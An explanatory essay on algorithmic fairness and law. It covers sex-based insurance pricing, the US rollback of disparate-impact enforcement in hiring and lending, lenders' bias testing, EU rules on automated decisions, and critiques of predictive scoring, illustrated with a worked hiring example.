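The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Suppose a man's pension costs $100 a month and a woman's costs $115. With equal numbers of men and women, everyone would pay $107.50, so each man would pay $7.50 more than a man's pension costs. The court answered that insurance always works this way, since healthy workers help pay for unhealthy ones, and that Title VII contains no defence based on cost. But it refused to order refunds, partly because sudden large payments could have damaged pension funds.

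The objection is stronger when people can leave. If men drop out of a voluntary scheme because $107.50 is a bad deal for them, the price for those who stay rises towards $115. An employer can avoid this by making everyone join, and a legislature can reduce it by binding every insurer to the same rule.

The European Union took the second course. A 2004 directive barred insurers from pricing by sex, but let member states exempt them where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 2012. The court's reasoning was narrower than the reasoning in Manhart. It held that because the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance, an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's purpose.

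Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had argued more broadly that sex often stands in for habits and working conditions that insurers find harder to record, and that nobody would let a health insurer charge by skin colour because of statistics on skin cancer. The ruling left some people worse off, such as careful young women who had paid less than young men for car insurance. Insurers can still use some proxies for sex. Under the European Commission's guidance, they may price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size itself affects the risk.

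### Disparate impact in American law

Both rulings concerned practices that openly took a person's sex into account. In American law, disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral, such as a preference for certain postcodes, disadvantages a protected group without good reason. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, outline the three stages of such a case in employment. First, the applicant shows that a practice harms a protected group more than others. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm.

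Congress wrote this test into Title VII in 1991, so it was still the law on hiring in late 2026, although the federal government had largely stopped enforcing it. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close complaints that relied on it, though rejected applicants can still sue.

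The position in lending is less settled. Since 1977 the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a final rule, which its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page describes as a clarification of what the Act requires. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August.

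A regulator's reading of a statute does not bind the courts, which have consistently found that the Act does cover disparate impact. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit to overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) gives their lawyers' account. The Fair Housing Act separately prohibits disparate impact in mortgages. A lender still may not refuse a loan because of race or sex, but whether it must justify using postcodes that disadvantage Black applicants now depends on the type of loan and on what the courts decide.

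### What lenders did under the old rule

American lenders tested their models for bias long before most companies did. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders tested for bias before the rule changed. Every interviewee from a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending.

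These teams review the features first. Some institutions keep a red list of features that no model may use, a yellow list of features that need study and a green list of features with a clear link to repaying debts. Models that approve or price loans then get a test of their results. Lenders mostly don't ask applicants their race, so the teams estimate it from surname and address. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio:

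adverse impact ratio = approval rate in the protected group / approval rate in the comparison group

In the hiring example, the ratio is 0.04 for the original model and 0.14 if the common average of 55 replaces the two group averages.

If a model does badly, many lenders search for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Most remove one feature at a time and retrain, which works poorly when several features are proxies for the same group. A few lenders build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. Even these lenders would reject the common average, because it raises the typical error by about 8 per cent.

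Other lenders accept no loss of performance. One interviewee recalled modellers arguing that a change of one millionth in a standard measure of accuracy was meaningful. Another complained that firms let a model get worse by several per cent before retraining it, but would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

Lawyers worry that using race to repair a model would itself be illegal discrimination. Many lenders therefore withhold racial data, and even test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

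One institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and considered the model low-risk if the two matched. The model in the example of the repealed lending law would pass this check, because it reproduces past defaults exactly.

Interviewees agreed that inspections drove testing more than lawsuits did. Bank examiners visit whether or not anyone has complained, while the employment regulator mostly waits for complaints. One supplier said of lenders, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." If so, testing will probably decline now that federal examiners have stopped looking for disparate impact. The interviews can't show how much discrimination the testing prevented, and Black and colleagues interviewed nobody at a small lender.

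### European limits on automated decisions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. The Act's preamble gives nationality, birthplace, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of traits that should not be enough without reasonable suspicion based on facts. Several of these traits would also fail Jorgensen's condition that people be able to avoid a feature through their own choices.

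The ban still allows many uses of predictive software. Police may use it to help them assess whether someone took part in a crime if they already have verifiable facts that link the person to it. Customs officers may use it to predict, from known trafficking routes, where smugglers hide drugs. Software that forecasts burglaries by district generally falls outside the ban because it makes no prediction about a particular person, although it can still create a feedback loop.

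The word "solely" leaves the largest gap. A tool that combines a profile with other evidence can be lawful, and the Act classes such tools as high-risk, along with most systems for hiring and credit scoring. Its rules for high-risk systems do not forbid the prediction, but they require checks on the training data and human oversight, among other things.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, if the person has explicitly consented, or if another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

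In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to grant or refuse credit. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the ruling rejected companies' earlier argument that a score was not a decision. In 2025 the court ruled for an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. Neither ruling requires a company to reverse a refusal, so the value of a human review depends on what the reviewer is willing to consider.

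### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a standard for such reviews. Before applying a model to a person, a decision-maker should take enough care to rule out that she is an exception, rather than presume that the model suits her. It should take more care when the decision could do her more harm. They base this standard on dignity and compare it with a line of US Supreme Court cases that forbid automatic death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender.

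The test has three parts:

- **Harm:** how badly each possible decision could hurt the person.
- **Individualisation:** how much relevant information about her the model takes into account.
- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the prediction remains, both because information is missing and because some things can't be known in advance.

The employer refused the applicant from group B with an earlier rating of 70 because the model predicted 62, below the cutoff of 64. Losing the job is a serious harm if she is out of work, and a worse one if other employers use the same model. The prediction is poorly individualised, since it uses only one rating and her group. It is also highly uncertain, because about one in three applicants like her would perform at 64 or better.

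Some of that uncertainty is avoidable. If the employer got a second, equally reliable rating for everyone in her position, about one in four would clear the cutoff. Other uncertainty would remain, because nobody can know what training she will get or who will manage her. Collecting more facts can also add uncertainty, because a program that looks for similar past cases finds fewer of them as the description of a person gets more detailed.

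She would not have to prove that the model was wrong about her, which is impossible if the employer never hires her. Cen and Raghavan imagine a model that recommends criminal sentences by coin toss, which is sometimes right but which no court should use. To challenge the refusal, she would argue that the employer took too little care, and on these figures she has a good case. The employer could answer that doing better would cost too much or unduly harm others. She could then propose a cheaper improvement, such as a second rating only for people within a few points of the cutoff.

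The test doesn't settle how certain an employer must be. Cen and Raghavan advise choosing the less harmful option when in doubt, but an employer with one vacancy and several applicants has to reject someone. In bail, the option less harmful to the defendant may be more dangerous for someone else. The test works best where the decision-maker can easily find out more, and where saying yes to one person doesn't disadvantage another.

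### Exceptions for some tenants

Software can make exceptions without any new right, as Kiviat, Greene and Yoon found in a 2026 study of how American landlords screen tenants (reviewed by Ari Waldman in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship). Small landlords often call an applicant to ask about a missed payment or a repossessed car. Large landlords agree in advance with a screening company on which problems in an applicant's record the software will ignore for everyone.

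Both kinds of landlord forgave problems that did not seem to be the applicant's fault, seemed to be over, or seemed unrelated to renting. The large landlords had to imagine the explanation for a problem. They often excused medical debt, since anyone can fall ill, and student debt, since the applicant had tried to get an education. They did not excuse evictions, because the software could not distinguish a blameless tenant from a bad one. Exceptions also depended on how credit agencies sorted their data, because the software could exclude a type of debt only if the report listed it separately.

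These exceptions are also stereotypes, though favourable ones. They help people whose troubles are familiar to executives, but not people with unusual stories. Someone whose eviction followed an earlier injustice gets no chance to explain this, so the software may compound that injustice.

Personal discretion isn't reliably fairer. The small landlords were more willing to forgive even serious criminal records if they found the explanation persuasive. But NLIHC's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021), which describes interviews with 157 landlords and property managers in four cities, reports that renters often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial and ethnic stereotypes before a landlord would see them as good tenants.

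### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics would put the burden on the model's owner from the start. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses "predictive optimization" to mean systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and decide how to treat them based on that prediction. The paper collects 47 examples and examines eight in detail, including COMPAS, a hiring tool, a lender's model and the health-cost software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

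Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that undermine those claims. Three are by now familiar: labels that miss what matters, training data from a different population and unequal performance between groups. The other four are these:

- **A good prediction can lead to a bad decision.** Setting high bail because someone seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely.
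- **Some outcomes are hard to predict with any method.** With thousands of facts about each child in a long-running study, machine learning predicted how the children would fare about as well as simple models with a few variables.
- **People can't easily contest the result.** Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on the basis of incorrect data, and in 2021 the government resigned. Proper appeals would need staff, which reduces the savings from automation.
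- **People adapt to the score.** Applicants fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement, which rewards those who know the trick.

The researchers found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate until its developer answers these objections, and they provide 27 questions for this purpose. They require more justification when the decision is severe, when people have no alternative, when the system imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity, and when a government makes the decision. For example, a travel agency needs little justification for predicting who wants a holiday.

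For many of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, the evidence is circumstantial or comes from a similar product, partly because companies publish so little. The eight systems were also chosen for their impact, so they may not be typical. But the conclusion is only about who has to produce the evidence, and the developer usually has it.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), one of the four researchers, takes the argument further. He spent years writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning, but now thinks it is mostly a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness belongs to the whole system of institutions and people that makes a decision. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime he has not committed.

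Narayanan gives an example from hiring. Reporters found that a video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool like that might treat every group alike and still be useless. Employers also impose such tools mostly on people applying for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and comparing groups within one tool can't reveal that pattern. Vendors advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its tool predicts job performance.

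The same risk score can also lead to different results depending on the judge. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, a gap that testing the scores alone would not have revealed. Within each county the two groups gained about equally, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.

"Category error" is too strong for some cases, though. Obermeyer and colleagues found the faulty label in the health-cost software by comparing groups. Narayanan accepts that such statistics can be useful for diagnosis, but he objects to treating them as the goal.

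### Whether people judge better

Defenders of scores reply that critics compare the scores with an ideal decision-maker. Without the software, a landlord, caseworker or judge would decide, and they can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

The strongest evidence for using scores comes from a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Narayanan cites. In their simulation, following a model's predictions instead of judges' decisions cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall in either case. However, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

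Dressel and Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS software. In another study, only about 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it lacked. But judges may have good reasons for an override that lowers accuracy, such as thinking a young defendant less to blame.

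Even a risk score that predicts more accurately than every judge may not be accurate enough to justify jailing people. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that detention could be justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool could identify such people.

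Neither managers nor models are generally better at assessing applicants, but an employer can run its own comparison by having both assess the same applicants separately and checking the assessments against later performance. To do this, it would have to hire some applicants whom the managers, the model or both would reject.

### Public rules, lotteries and help

Wang and colleagues also consider simple public rules as an alternative to judges and models, as in the early distribution of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and people above a certain age, although a model could have ranked everyone by risk of death. Age predicts risk, but health workers also came early because they had put themselves in danger for others. People could understand the order, argue about it and work out when their turn would come. Such rules still generalise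 about groups, and well-organised groups may lobby for a better place.

A partial lottery selects at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This avoids relying on predictions more than their limited accuracy justifies, and it gives people who look slightly worse on paper a real chance, though it would be a poor way to decide who goes to jail.

The hiring example shows what an employer might lose by using these options. In each row below, the employer hires about 13 per cent of all applicants. The last two columns give the average performance of the people hired, depending on why group B has lower ratings.

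| How the employer chooses | Share of recruits from B | Performance, real gap | Performance, biased managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the group label, cutoff of 64 | 4% | 67.5 | 67.9 |
| Public rule: earlier rating of at least 67.6 | 15% | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| Lottery among those rated at least 65 | 18% | 65.9 | 67.7 |

The public rule does almost as well as the model if the gap is real, and better if the managers were biased. It also hires far more people from group B. The model's advantage is small because most of the people it hires have high ratings and would be hired under the public rule too. The lottery does worse because about three in ten of those who qualify lose the draw, including some of the best. If the rating were less reliable, the group label would add more to the predictions, and the public rule would lose more by ignoring it.

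The last alternative is to use the prediction to help people, which usually makes a wrong prediction much less harmful, or to skip the prediction and spend the money on help. Courts can remind defendants about their hearings instead of jailing those who seem likely to miss them. An employer could train applicants who fall just short.

Prediction also costs money that could pay for help. Suppose a city can afford 100 grants, and half of its many eligible applicants are in severe need. If it chooses at random, about 50 grants reach people in severe need. If a model costs the same as 20 grants, the city has 80 left, and the model does better only if at least 63 per cent of those go to people in severe need. A city can make this calculation before it collects any data. Narayanan cites work by Perdomo showing that expanding access can, under certain conditions, do more good than predicting more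 accurately.
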